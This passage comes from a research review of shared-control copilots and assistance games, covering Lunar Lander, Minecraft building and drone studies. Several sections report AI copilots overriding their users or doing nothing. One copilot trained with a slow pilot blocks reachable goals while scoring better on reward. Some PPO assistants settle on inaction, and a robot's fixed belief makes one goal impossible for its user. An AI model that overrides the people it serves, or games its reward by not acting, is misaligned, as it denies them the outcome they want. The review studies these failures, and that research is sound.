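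| Greedy: picks the best so far, but at random 10% of the time | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling: picks each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit: favours options it is unsure about | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index: close to the mathematical optimum | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

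Training with a person who already knows the best option produced a copilot that treated learners' early experiments as settled preferences, and it left four of the five learners worse off than they were alone. A copilot trained with one kind of learner could also harm another, as when the one trained with the upper-credible-limit strategy left the greedy learner 2.20 worse off. The greedy learner was the safest to train with, because the resulting copilot helped every strategy that had much room for improvement.

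These results come from programs that follow fixed rules in a game with no physical state, and Chan and colleagues say they don't know how people learn in such situations. The result that should carry over to shared control is the gap between the columns. Within each row, the requests come from the same strategy and only the copilot's training differs.

### Explore, observe, exploit

In a variant of the game, the copilot moves first. It either picks an option itself or lets the person pick, and it learns about the person only in the rounds when the person picks. The trained copilot first tried all the options evenly, so that the person could see what each was worth. Then it let the person choose and watched. For the remaining rounds, it picked the option that the person seemed to favour.

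The opening exploration phase appeared only when the copilot had trained with people who were learning, because a person who already knows the best option needs no demonstration. The exploration is a form of shaping, but it also serves the person, since the only reward in the game is theirs.

### The same information in an unfamiliar code

In the two-pad example, a pilot who has the controls backwards and presses *away* from the wanted pad 80% of the time still conveys 0.28 bits per press about which pad they want. But a copilot trained with ordinary pilots flies to the pad the press points to, so it succeeds on only 20% of flights, compared with 50% if it ignored the pilot and guessed.

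Training with both kinds of pilot doesn't solve the problem by itself. If half of all pilots press away from their pad, the copilot can't infer anything about the pad from a single press by a pilot it doesn't know, so its success rate falls back to 50%. To do better, it would have to remember the pilot from one flight to the next. After one flight whose outcome it knows, it could identify the pilot's habit with 80% confidence and succeed on 68% of second flights. If only one pilot in ten has the reversed habit, following the press works on 74% of flights overall, but on only 20% of flights with those pilots.

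Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) make the same point with a keyboard in *First Contact*. Scrambling the keys keeps a one-to-one match between keys and letters, so the typist can still produce any letter, but hardly anyone could type on it. They propose training an interface without any task reward, by maximising the mutual information between the person's commands and the changes that follow in the environment. In 540,000 examples of people using keyboards and eye-gaze controls, the average rank correlation between this mutual information score and task performance was 0.43.

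In the two-pad game, however, the score alone doesn't distinguish a copilot that flies to the pressed pad from one that always flies to the other pad, because the press predicts the landing equally well in both cases. The person's reaction should distinguish them. Reddy and colleagues assume that people give more consistent commands when an interface is intuitive, and that more consistent commands raise the score. In a study with 12 people and a distorted computer mouse, the method took less than 30 minutes to find a mapping that got people to their targets faster than a random mapping did.

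### Copilots with pilots they did not train with

Reddy and colleagues (2018) tested each trained copilot with every simulated pilot in Lunar Lander and reported each pair's success rate over 100 flights.

| Pilot during training | Tested with no pilot | Tested with signalling pilot | Tested with slow pilot | Tested with error-prone pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 29% | 4% |
| Signalling | 18% | 46% | 31% | 23% |
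| Slow | 0% | 0% | 31% | 23% |
| Error-prone | 10% | 10% | 38% | 21% |

The signalling pilot followed the same rule in all four tests, so its key presses always carried the direction of the flags. Only the copilot that had trained with it had learned to use that information. With that copilot, the team succeeded on 46% of flights. With each of the other three, it succeeded on at most 10%.

Decoding the pilot's signals seems to account for 28 of the 46 percentage points. The same copilot landed at the flags on 18% of flights with no pilot, probably because it had learned to come down somewhere instead of hovering and sometimes reached the flags by chance.

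The choice of copilot hardly mattered for the slow pilot, which mainly needs the craft kept steady. Its success rate ranged from 29% to 38% across copilots, and differences that small could easily be chance with 100 flights each. A mismatched copilot can also do harm. The error-prone pilot succeeded on 4% of flights with the copilot that had trained without a pilot, compared with 15% when it flew alone.

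### People who are wrong about the physics

Pilots can unintentionally express their intent in a way that a copilot doesn't recognize. People playing Lunar Lander tend to fire the main engine too late, as if gravity were weaker than it is. A copilot that assumes they understand the game would have to interpret the delay as a wish to come down fast or as random error. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) suggest in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* that such pilots are often acting sensibly given their mistaken beliefs about the game's physics.

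Their method first estimates those beliefs. People play towards known landing sites, and the program searches for the version of the game's physics in which their key presses would have been most sensible. It needs several sites because, with only one, any behaviour could be explained by assuming that the person thinks every key leads straight to that site.

The program then uses the estimate to translate each keypress. It works out where the person expected the craft to go next and picks the action that comes closest to producing that movement in the real game. In terms of the two-pad game, the program learns the pilot's code from flights with known destinations and can then apply it without being told where the pilot wants to land.

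Twelve people tried it. The estimated physics had a slower game speed than the real one, which fits the late engine firing. With the translation, players significantly more often landed at the flags and significantly less often crashed. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average rating for "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. The average for "my actions were carried out" rose from 4.83 to 5.50, which could be chance.

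In a separate simulation, Reddy and colleagues found that a standard method for inferring goals failed when the pilot's beliefs were wrong, but worked once it used estimates of those beliefs. More data would not have fixed the standard method, because systematic errors don't average out. One weakness of the translation is that it treats the person's beliefs as fixed. Players who had the assistance agreed much more strongly that they improved over time (5.83 versus 3.08), so some of them may have been revising their beliefs about the game as they played.

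### Better simulated pilots

A copilot learns how the pilot it trains with signals intent through the controls, so designers who train in simulation need a simulated pilot that behaves like the eventual users. Sha and colleagues built a look-up pilot that compares the gripper's position, rotation and opening with the recordings, then replays the next 5 to 15 commands from one of the closest matches. It also adds smooth random disturbances.

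While a copilot is learning, it pushes the robot into positions that the person never reached in the recordings. A network that imitates the person has to extrapolate there and may produce commands that no person would give. The look-up pilot addresses this by giving only commands that someone once gave, apart from the added disturbances.

The researchers then tested the copilot with other simulated pilots on the nut-threading task. An expert pilot scored 0.61 alone and 0.74 with the copilot. A delayed version of the expert rose from 0.49 to 0.65, a version with added errors from 0.24 to 0.69, and the imitating network from 0.03 to 0.21. But in the peg task, the copilot lowered the expert's score from 0.99 to 0.93.

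These figures probably overstate how well the copilot would do with new pilots. The team made the expert by training a network on 2,000 successful runs of this copilot, and made the delayed and error-prone pilots from the expert. All three therefore probably move in ways that resemble those runs. The imitating network was not trained on the copilot's runs, and the nut-threading score stayed lowest with that pilot.

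The tests with people are better evidence. Novices meshing gears did better with this copilot than with one that had trained with the imitating network, and they rated it higher for understanding their intent correctly. But the method assumes that people steer the same way with a copilot as they did in the recordings without one, which Sha and colleagues name as a limitation.

### People who adjust to the assistance

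Aronson and Short (2024) tested that assumption directly in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*. Twenty-four people used arrow keys to steer a fast-moving ball into bubbles, for one minute in each of three modes. In the first, the keys alone controlled the ball. In the second, the ball followed the average of the person's command and a program's. In the third, the program steered alone and used the key presses only to infer which bubble the person was trying to reach.

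People popped more bubbles when the program did more, and they also changed how they played. With averaged control, ten described steering in a general direction and leaving the details to the program. In the inference-only mode, ten described pressing keys at random and eight described pressing very little. Their recorded keypresses did differ between the modes, with long stretches of the same command when the program steered alone.

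The inputs were therefore least informative in the mode that used them only for inference. If ten of 24 pilots in the two-pad game pressed at random, a copilot that couldn't tell them from the others would succeed on about 68% of flights, and the information in a press would fall from 0.28 to 0.09 bits. The bubble players lost nothing by pressing at random, because every bubble was worth ten points. People who wanted to hit a particular bubble might have kept steering.

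A second experiment used a real robot arm and gave people a reason to care about the task. Thirty passers-by tried to pick up one of two cups of sweets while the "assistance" pulled the arm towards three arbitrary points away from the cups. In their first four attempts, which weighted the person's and the program's commands equally, they succeeded 35% of the time. Everyone succeeded at least once in eight attempts, though the later attempts were easier for about half of them.

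To succeed, participants had to push against the program's pull. If the program and the person have equal weight, a person who wants the arm to hover over a cup while the program pulls left must push right just as hard. A copilot that treats each push as pointing at the goal would place the goal to the right. Some participants also moved the stick just to see how the arm responded, and those movements don't point at any goal. Others found positions where the arm stayed put almost by itself, and then gave very little input.

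Changing one's mind can also be hard. In the two-pad game, after ten presses to the left and none to the right, a Bayesian copilot assigns the left pad about a million times the probability of the right. A pilot who then wants the right pad needs ten presses to the right to bring the odds back to even. In *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, Aronson and Short (2024) point out that this runaway confidence makes switching goals take more effort the more input the person has already given. They also show that assistance can make some motions impossible, whatever input the person gives.

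### When the pilot stops steering

The more reliably a copilot carries out a task, the less reason the pilot has to keep steering. In the drone study by Reddy and colleagues, people flying alone gave commands at a steady rate throughout the flight. With the copilot, they turned the camera towards the chosen object first and then left the rest to the copilot. This did no harm, because the drone's heading still indicated which object they had chosen. If nothing in the task's state indicates the pilot's intent, a copilot without memory can't infer it once the pilot stops steering.

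*Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot arm that learns a person's routine tasks, such as opening a drawer, and takes over more of the work once it recognises one. One of the ten participants said that "by the end I didn't provide any assistance", and the robot had still moved the right way. Jonnavittula and Losey note that users may stop giving input altogether once they trust the robot to recognise the task, and that their method does not account for this.

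A copilot can get evidence from a pilot who doesn't touch the controls. Suppose the two-pad copilot heads left, and pilots press right on 80% of the flights where left is wrong and on 20% of those where it is correct. If the pilot doesn't press, left is correct 80% of the time, so the absence of a press is as informative as a press. But it only indicates approval if the pilot would have pressed had left been wrong. A pilot who has stopped watching won't press in either case, so the absence of a press then carries no information.

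The copilot can't tell the two pilots apart until something goes wrong. Designers could distinguish them by having the copilot occasionally start towards the wrong goal, somewhere safe, and measuring how often the person corrects it. The people reaching for sweets, who controlled half of the arm's motion, did correct the robot. Many of the people whose keys had no direct effect on the ball stopped trying. The two tasks differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that people keep giving useful input while they can see it working.

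Assistance can also degrade the inputs of people who keep steering. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, point out that pilots may be unable to tell their own commands from the copilot's corrections. A pilot who gives a wrong command, gets corrected and succeeds may think the command worked and repeat it. Their method estimates where help makes the most difference to the pilot's results, guides the pilot towards those situations, and then reduces the help there so that the pilot can see what their own commands do. In driving simulations with 60 people, it improved unassisted skill up to seven times as much as ordinary blended control did.

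These changes also enter the data that copilots learn from. Jonnavittula and Losey's robot stores each session and periodically retrains itself to predict the person's next command. Once someone has learned to leave the drawer to the robot, the new recordings show almost nothing but an idle joystick, so an accurate prediction from them would be no command. Reddy and colleagues designed their information score to avoid a related failure. An interface can make people's commands perfectly predictable by frustrating them until they always give the same one, so the score also rewards variety in the commands.

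## Policies that never learn to use the person's input

A copilot trained on recordings of an idle joystick can't learn to decode the pilot's intent, because the recordings contain no information about it. Other copilots receive informative input throughout training and still ignore it. Ignoring the input may yield more reward than any policy that uses it, in which case further training won't help. Alternatively, a policy that uses the input may get more reward, but training failed to find it.

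### When ignoring earns the most

In the two-pad game, a pilot presses towards the pad they want with probability 0.8 and towards the other with probability 0.2, so one press can outweigh odds of up to four to one. When 90% of pilots want the left pad, as in the earlier example, the odds are nine to one. A copilot without a memory therefore does best by always landing on the left, even though this fails every pilot who wants the right pad.

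A memory helps, though the minority still fares worse. With three presses to go on, the best policy lands on the right pad only if all three point there. The overall success rate is then

0.9 × 0.992 + 0.1 × 0.512 ≈ 0.944

Pilots who want the left pad nearly always get it, and those who want the right pad get it about half the time. Designers could instead train a memoryless copilot with equal numbers of both kinds of pilot. It would obey every press and serve both groups equally well, but its average success rate in use would be 80%. More training can't settle which copilot is better, because that depends on how much the designers care about the minority.

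Heavy penalties for mistakes can make doing nothing the best policy. Suppose pilots want the two pads equally often, and landing on the wrong one costs 5. A copilot that obeys one press earns an average of

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2

per flight, while one that hovers until time runs out earns 0. Landing pays only if the copilot is more than five-sixths sure of the pad, and one press makes it only 80% sure. If it can wait for three presses and follow the majority, it earns

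0.896 × 1 − 0.104 × 5 = 0.376

The copilot can do better still by hovering whenever the three presses disagree. All three agree on 52% of flights, and landing only then earns an average of 0.472. With these rewards, a good copilot will often hesitate or do nothing even though it uses every press.

### How training can settle on doing nothing

A copilot that is still learning may never discover that waiting for three presses is better than hovering. Before it learns what the presses mean, it picks the right pad half the time and averages a reward of −2 per landing. At 70% accuracy, it still averages −0.8. Hovering beats both, so training can push the copilot to stop landing before it decodes the presses well enough for landing to score better. Once it rarely lands, it also gets little evidence about what the presses mean.

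Laidlaw and colleagues encountered a much larger version of this problem in an assistance game, also called "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". At each step, the person and the assistant both receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H is the person's action, a_R is the assistant's, and θ is the goal, which only the person can see. Because the reward depends on the true goal rather than the person's approval, the assistant gains nothing by making a bad result look good. Earlier experiments with these games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

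Laidlaw and colleagues' game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. Each location in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid can hold air or one of nine types of block. The person sees the finished house as a transparent overlay, but the assistant sees only what the person builds. Placing or removing a block earns 1 point if it brings the structure closer to the goal and loses 1 point if it takes the structure further away. Some help, such as digging out the foundation, requires little knowledge of the goal, while adding the final decorations requires a lot.

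The team first trained assistants with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm that runs the current policy through many games and makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. During training, a program that imitated recorded players stood in for the person. The assistant easily learned to build houses when it could see the goal. When the goal was hidden, the assistant trained with standard PPO built none of the house, and the simulated person needed as many actions as when building alone.

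The team attributes this failure to a noisy reward, from which PPO must learn both what the person wants and how to help. The reward is noisy because it also depends on the person's actions, which the assistant controls only indirectly, and because even a placement that is sensible given everything the assistant has seen will sometimes be wrong and lower the reward by 1. Early in training, the clearest pattern is that placing and breaking blocks usually lowers the reward, so the policy "converges to building little to nothing". Some assistants only moved around or stood still. Others repeatedly placed and broke the same block, for almost no net reward or penalty.

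Several changes to PPO helped a little. Removing the network's memory raised the assistant's share of the house to 2.2%. Basing the reward only on the assistant's own actions, a change the researchers warn could be dangerous, raised it to 3.5%. An extra training signal for choosing the right type of block brought it to 7.2%.

### Separating prediction from action

Their remedy, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, the program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level. Its network reads the history of the game and has four *heads*, which are separate output layers on top of a shared network:

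- The policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- The value head estimates how much reward is still to come.
- The goal head gives, for every location in the grid, a probability for each type of block in the finished house.
- The human-action head predicts what the person will do next.

The assistant uses these predictions to plan with a tree search, which simulates possible continuations of the game. Each simulation has five steps:

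1. The search picks an assistant action, favouring those that have done well in earlier simulations and those that the policy head rates highly but the search has rarely tried.
2. It draws a human action from the predicted probabilities.
3. It works out the resulting structure and estimates the reward by averaging over the goals that the goal head considers possible.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it has not simulated before, where the value head estimates the remaining reward.
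5. It uses the total to update the value of every assistant action along the way.

Averaging in the third step removes much of the noise. Suppose an empty location has a 70% chance of being stone in the finished house, a 20% chance of staying empty and a 10% chance of being wood. Placing stone there gives a reward of 1 if the location should be stone, −1 if it should be empty and 0 if it should be wood, because it would still need one correction. The search therefore assigns the placement a value of 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. A PPO assistant would receive only the reward for the actual house, mixed with the effects of everything else that happened around that time.

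During training, the assistant runs 100 simulations before each action and favours the actions the search tried most often. The policy head learns to reproduce the search's choices, and the value head learns from the rewards that followed. The goal head is trained on the true goals, and the human-action head is trained on the simulated person's actions. A penalty discourages the goal head from changing its predictions too fast, because it otherwise overfits to the houses it has seen most recently. Without that penalty, the assistant's share of the house fell from 25% to 18% in a smaller test.

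| Assistant | House completed by both | Blocks placed or broken by simulated person | House built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Standard PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search in use | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

These results show that PPO's inaction was a failure of training, because a much better policy existed for the same game and the same simulated person. They also support part of the team's explanation. Adding a goal head with the same training signal to the best version of PPO cut the assistant's share from 7.2% to 2.8%, so predicting the goal is not enough if the policy still has to learn from noisy reward how to act on the prediction. Memory had slightly hurt PPO, but without it AssistanceZero's contribution fell to about zero.

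Sixteen people then tried the assistant. After one practice build, each built the same house four more times in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a skilled helper, and with an experienced human player. Participants did not know which assistant was which. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it often broke the other wrong ones. This behavior is better evidence of decoding intent than the number of actions saved, because an assistant could save some actions by building what most houses have in common.

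The method requires knowing the true goal of every training game. This is easy in a simulation that generates the goals, but a drone pilot who only presses a success button at the end of a flight does not label the goal.

### Does a copilot need an explicit belief?

*Dreaming to Assist* (DeCastro, Silva and colleagues, 2024) argues that a copilot that adds its own steering and throttle commands to a racing driver's has to infer the driver's intent explicitly. Some of the paper's simulated drivers want to overtake an opponent and others want to stay behind. In a second set of experiments, drivers prefer to pass on the left or on the right. The copilot, Dream2Assist, learns from labelled examples to predict the driver's objective, and it earns reward for serving the objective it has inferred.

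The team compared it with Dreamer, a similar copilot that does not predict the objective. On a straight stretch of track, Dreamer intervened very little. On a section with sharp turns, it pushed drivers with a preference for one side to stay behind the opponent, so they got further along the track but failed to overtake.

This comparison does not show that Dreamer failed because it lacked an intent predictor. Its reward covered collisions, staying on the track and finishing, but not the driver's objective, so training did not reward it for decoding intent. Both copilots were also penalized for the size of their interventions, which encouraged them to do little. Dream2Assist did not always serve the drivers' objectives better, either. In eight comparisons, covering the two objectives in each experiment on both stretches of track, drivers got further with Dream2Assist in six but scored higher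 on their own objective in only four. The results varied widely between drivers.

Farhadi and colleagues made a more direct comparison with their 2026 system, BRACE. Besides the Bayesian belief described earlier, BRACE has a separately trained expert that supplies a command for reaching a goal. A policy network receives the belief's full set of probabilities, the person's input and the distances to obstacles, and chooses the weight α for averaging the person's command with the expert's.

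Twelve people used a game controller to move a cursor past obstacles to one of several targets. They worked alone, with BRACE, with a Q-learning copilot like the one Reddy and colleagues built for the lander, and in a mode where they set the amount of help themselves. They also used the intervention method introduced in *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan et al., 2024), which takes over only when it estimates that the copilot's action is better than the person's.

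| Assistance | Success | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1% | 8.4 s |
| Amount of help set by the person | 86.8% | 4.5 s |
| Q-learning copilot | 89.8% | 5.6 s |
| Intervention method | 92.5% | 5.1 s |
| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.3 s |

The team also simulated a robot arm that had to put a cube in one of three similar bins without hitting obstacles. BRACE succeeded on 86% of attempts, the Q-learning copilot on 74% and the intervention method on 68%. These results are consistent with the 2018 lander simulations, in which an inferred goal was more useful than raw key presses.

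But BRACE had other advantages over the Q-learning copilot besides its belief. It could draw on the expert, and its training progressed from easy to difficult tasks. It also showed people which goal it had inferred and how much it was helping, which may have made its mistakes easier to correct. A better test of the belief is to compare BRACE with a version that always gave the policy equal probabilities for all goals. This version still received the person's input, but its success rate was 7.4% lower and it took 27% longer. The belief therefore seems to have helped, though probably less than the comparison with the copilot suggests.

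Another test shows that BRACE did not simply let the expert do the task. The researchers weakened the expert until it succeeded on only 63% of attempts by itself. BRACE still succeeded on 90.5% with that expert, which would be hard to do without using the person's input.

### What the belief costs

To get a usable belief, Farhadi and colleagues needed a list of possible goals, a model of how people steer towards them, and 1,968 recorded cursor movements with known targets. BRACE's reward also includes the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true goal, so the designers have to know that goal throughout training. With all this, the belief was right about the target 75% of the time when the person was a quarter of the way there, and 91% of the time at the halfway point.

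Each goal on the list adds computation because the system evaluates every goal separately. That works for three bins, but 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses are too many to list. AssistanceZero avoids the list by predicting the block at each of the 1,100 locations separately. These predictions can represent that each wall block is equally likely to be stone or wood, but not that all the wall blocks will be the same material. The assistant has to infer such connections as the person builds.

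The model of the person can also make the belief about their goal far too confident. In the earlier example with two goals at a right angle, a straight push towards A made A about three times as likely as B when the reliability setting β was 1. The value that best fitted Farhadi and colleagues' recordings was 10, at which the same push favours A by about 60,000 to one. This may suit someone with steady hands, but for someone with a tremor, one bad push could almost rule out the goal they want. BRACE smooths the probabilities over time and recalibrates them, which should reduce the problem. It also kept at least 92% of its best performance in tests on a simulated person with varying amounts of noise. But that noise stayed close to what the researchers had measured in real users, so the test is weak evidence about people who steer differently.

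### A belief that the person cannot change

An explicit belief about the person's goal can leave the person unable to get what they want, even when the model is correct and the person is perfectly rational. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, prove this with a small building game. Two blocks are already stacked, and a person and a robot will each add one more. One possible goal is a wide shape, with both new blocks at the side. Another is a tall shape, with one new block at the side and one on top, placed in either order. The person knows which shape they want and goes first.

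The robot assumes that the person acts as if building alone. Someone who wants the wide shape will always put their block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape could equally well put it at the side or on top, so the robot expects them to choose the side half the time. If b is the robot's initial probability for the wide shape, its probability after seeing a block at the side is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

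With b = 0.2, this is one-third. The robot still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person had put their block on top, the wide shape would have been impossible. Whenever b is below one-third, nothing the person does can produce the wide shape. The finished shape is always the same, even though the robot's placement depends on the person's.

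The arithmetic is the same as in the two-pad game with unequal wishes. Someone who wants the wide shape is twice as likely to place a block at the side as someone who wants the tall shape, so that placement can outweigh prior odds of at most two to one in favor of the tall shape. Assuming that the person is more rational doesn't help, because both placements are perfectly rational for someone who wants the tall shape.

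Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is a robot that expects the person to choose their action partly for what it will tell the robot. They derive its behaviour in stages:

1. They start with the person who acts as if building alone.
2. They work out how the first robot would respond to that person, allowing for occasional mistakes.
3. They work out what a person would do if they anticipated this response. Someone who wants the tall shape now prefers to put their block on top, because that leaves the first robot in no doubt. Someone who wants the wide shape still has to use the side.
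4. The final robot interprets the person's action in this light. A block at the side means the wide shape, and a block on top means the tall one.

One action is now enough for the person to get either shape, whatever the robot believed at the start. Signalling also doesn't reduce the person's reward, since putting the first block on top is as good a way as any to build the tall shape. The researchers prove that this pair of strategies is optimal in any game where every goal has its own signal and no signal reduces the person's reward. Finding the strategies takes little computation, whereas solving assistance games in general is intractable.

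The proof holds in the limit of perfectly rational players, and the demonstration uses two goals and no human participants. The demonstration also doesn't show what happens if people don't anticipate the robot. Suppose 20% of people want the wide shape, and those who want the tall one choose their first placement at random. The first robot always builds the tall shape, so it builds the right one for 80% of people. The final robot succeeds with everyone who wants the wide shape but only half of the others, or 60% of people overall. It does better than the first robot only if more than half of the people who want the tall shape learn to put their block on top instead of choosing at random.

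Researchers disagree about this trade-off. Some doubt that robots should interpret actions as deliberate signals, because doing so may make them more sensitive to wrong assumptions about the person. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot responds more to the person's actions even if its model is inaccurate, which gives the person more control over the outcome. The building game partly supports both positions. The final robot lets everyone get the shape they want, but only if they know which action to use.

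### The case for learning the belief

Defenders of end-to-end learning can accept that a belief is useful but still argue that engineers needn't specify it in advance, because training can shape it to help the copilot act well. Farhadi and colleagues tested this by training BRACE in three ways. It succeeded on 81.5% of attempts when they fitted the belief to the labelled recordings and then froze it, 90.7% when they trained the belief and the policy together from the start, and 94.9% when they fitted the belief first and then continued to train both.

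The frozen belief could be well calibrated and still lead the policy to help at the wrong moments, for example by backing off in a narrow passage. Joint training adjusts the probabilities to reduce such mistakes. This is good evidence that reward can improve a belief, although the belief was also trained on the true goals. But the adjustment weakens one of the main reasons for having an explicit belief, because an engineer who reads "70% cup A" can no longer assume that people want cup A in 70% of such cases.

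AssistanceZero also supports a version of the end-to-end position. Once trained, its policy head worked just as well without the search, choosing actions directly from the game history. The explicit goal predictions were needed only to train the policy. So a good end-to-end copilot may exist even where training on reward alone fails to produce one.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, remove the need for goal labels. They train a language model that can also process images to propose several goals a person might have, with a probability for each. Its reward is higher if those goals would make the person's observed actions likely, and it includes a bonus for keeping more than one possibility open:

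reward = Σ qᵢ log[P(actions | goal i) × P(goal i)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

Here qᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to goal i. Suppose the pilot in the two-pad game is equally likely to want either pad and has pressed left once. Assigning the left pad its correct probability, 0.8, gives a reward of −0.69 (using natural logarithms). Assigning it a probability of 1 gives −0.92, as does assigning 0.5, which treats both pads as equally likely. Ignoring the press therefore lowers the reward even before the copilot has learned to use it.

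In a grid world and a simulated household, small models trained this way were more accurate and much faster than methods that search through possible goals each time. Training still needs a planner or another language model to estimate how likely someone with a given goal is to take an action. If people don't behave as the planner or language model predicts, the trained model will learn to misinterpret them.

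Explicit models of people sometimes failed in this way in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, which trained assistants with eight different simulated people and tested every assistant with all eight. The assistants did worst after training with simulated people who chose nearly optimal actions. Those simulated people finished about 80% of the house in three minutes, while real participants finished 25%. The most useful simulations combined imitation of recorded players with some planning, and built about as fast as real people. An end-to-end copilot that trains with a simulated person depends on the same assumptions, even if it never represents them explicitly. It avoids them only by training with real people, which limits how much data it can collect.

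There is also a mathematical guarantee for assistants that have no model of the person's goal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which the person's goal may change every round, and the assistant sees only the person's action and the shared reward. The person follows an algorithm that plans for both players and rarely changes its strategy, which gives the assistant time to adapt. The assistant can use any learning algorithm that adapts well enough to such changes. Over many rounds, their average reward is then at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best pair of fixed strategies would have earned. The researchers prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

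The guarantee requires the person to follow the matching algorithm, which is demanding, and assumes that the assistant's behaviour does not affect what the person wants in later rounds. A policy can also meet the guarantee while ignoring the person's input. If 90% of pilots in the two-pad game want the left pad, a copilot that always lands there earns 90% of the maximum, well above the guaranteed 63%.

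## Copilots that override the person while keeping them safe

A copilot that always lands on the left pad fails some pilots because they want to land elsewhere. Several research teams have therefore built copilots that don't need to know the pilot's goal. These copilots keep the craft upright, or keep the pilot's options open, and let the pilot choose where to go. Their designers still have to specify, in a reward or a rule, what is acceptable whatever the pilot wants. If this specification is slightly wrong, the copilot can stop the pilot from doing what they want and still score well on everything the designers measure.

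### Telling a correction from an override

In one simulated flight in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, the pilot tried to fire the main engine while the craft was tipping, which would have flipped it over. The copilot rejected the command and used a side thruster instead. This was a correction because the pilot wanted to land upright between the flags and could still do so.

Changes that are each small and sensible can also add up to an override. Suppose a pilot tilts a drone by 5 degrees to fly towards a target, and the copilot keeps reducing the tilt to 1 degree because level flight is safer. The drone then accelerates only a fifth as fast. If it accelerates all the way, a flight that would have taken 20 seconds takes about 45, so a 30-second battery runs out before the drone reaches the target.

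The better test is whether the copilot's changes prevented the pilot from reaching a goal that the pilot's own commands would have reached. Researchers can apply this test only if they count successes separately from crashes.

### The residual copilot

Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, built a copilot that adds a correction a_r to the pilot's command a_h, so that the machine executes a_h + a_r. Training looks for the smallest corrections that keep the craft safe enough:

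minimise E[‖a_r‖] subject to J > d

Here ‖a_r‖ is the size of the correction, and J is the expected discounted total of a *goal-free* reward, which penalises crashing and leaving the area and is the same wherever the pilot wants to go. The designers set d, the minimum allowed value of J.

Schaff and Walter warn that a copilot can trivially satisfy a constraint against collisions by cancelling the person's commands and keeping the vehicle still. They discourage this by minimising the size of the copilot's corrections to those commands.

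That works only if letting the pilot move takes smaller corrections than stopping the pilot. Suppose the pilot's commands have an average size of 1, so cancelling them takes corrections of about 1 per step. A copilot that can keep the craft safe with corrections of 0.3 will let the pilot fly. If the pilot is so erratic that safe movement takes corrections of 1.2, holding the craft still takes less correction. The objective has no term for whether the pilot gets anywhere. The goal-free reward also includes a term that encourages low speed, so it isn't entirely neutral.

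The training method can add to the problem. It uses a weight λ that rises while the goal-free reward is below the floor and falls once the reward is above it. The size of the corrections makes up 1/(1 + λ) of the training objective, and the goal-free reward makes up λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 4, the corrections count for 20% and the reward for 80%. The longer a copilot stays below the floor, the less weight training gives to keeping its corrections small.

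The team tested copilots on a simulated drone that had to reach a floating target. The slow pilot was a competent program that repeated its last action with probability 0.8, and the error-prone pilot acted randomly half the time. The imitating pilot was a set of networks that copied 14 novices. The table gives results over 1,000 flights for each pair.

| Copilot trained with | Slow pilot: success | Slow pilot: crashes | Error-prone pilot: success | Error-prone pilot: crashes | Imitating pilot: success | Imitating pilot: crashes |
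|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copilot | 67.6% | 23.4% | 77.2% | 21.2% | 1.8% | 90.0% |
| Slow pilot | 6.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 7.5% | 0.5% | 18.3% |
| Error-prone pilot | 70.0% | 20.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 75.8% |
| Imitating pilot | 68.6% | 20.0% | 86.8% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The copilot trained with the slow pilot almost eliminated that pilot's crashes, but it also cut the success rate from 67.6% without assistance to 6.0%. On 93% of flights, the drone neither crashed nor reached the target. The slow pilot's commands were clearly usable, since they reached the target on most unassisted flights, so this copilot was overriding them. Schaff and Walter describe its effect as a strong stabilising force that prevents crashes at the expense of successes.

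This copilot raised the slow pilot's average reward from −24 to −0.3, while the other two each raised it only to −21. A designer who looked only at reward and crashes would have picked this copilot, even though it was the only one that kept the pilot from reaching the target.

The objective doesn't always lead to this outcome. The copilot trained with the error-prone pilot raised that pilot's success rate to 91.7% and nearly eliminated its crashes. A drone tips over if a pilot keeps repeating the same turning command, so the copilot trained with the slow pilot may have learned to counteract almost any sustained tilt, which could explain the difference.

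Schaff and Walter tested copilots trained with imitating pilots in studies with people. With a copilot, 16 people landed at the flags in Lunar Lander on 90% of flights on average. The same copilot helped them fly to a floating target, a task it had not trained for. In a separate drone study, 11 of 16 people crashed significantly less often with the copilot, and seven succeeded significantly more often. The participants rated it more helpful and trustworthy than a placebo that changed nothing, but many remarked that it often overrode their commands to stabilise the drone, so more flights ran out of time.

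### Limiting how often the copilot intervenes
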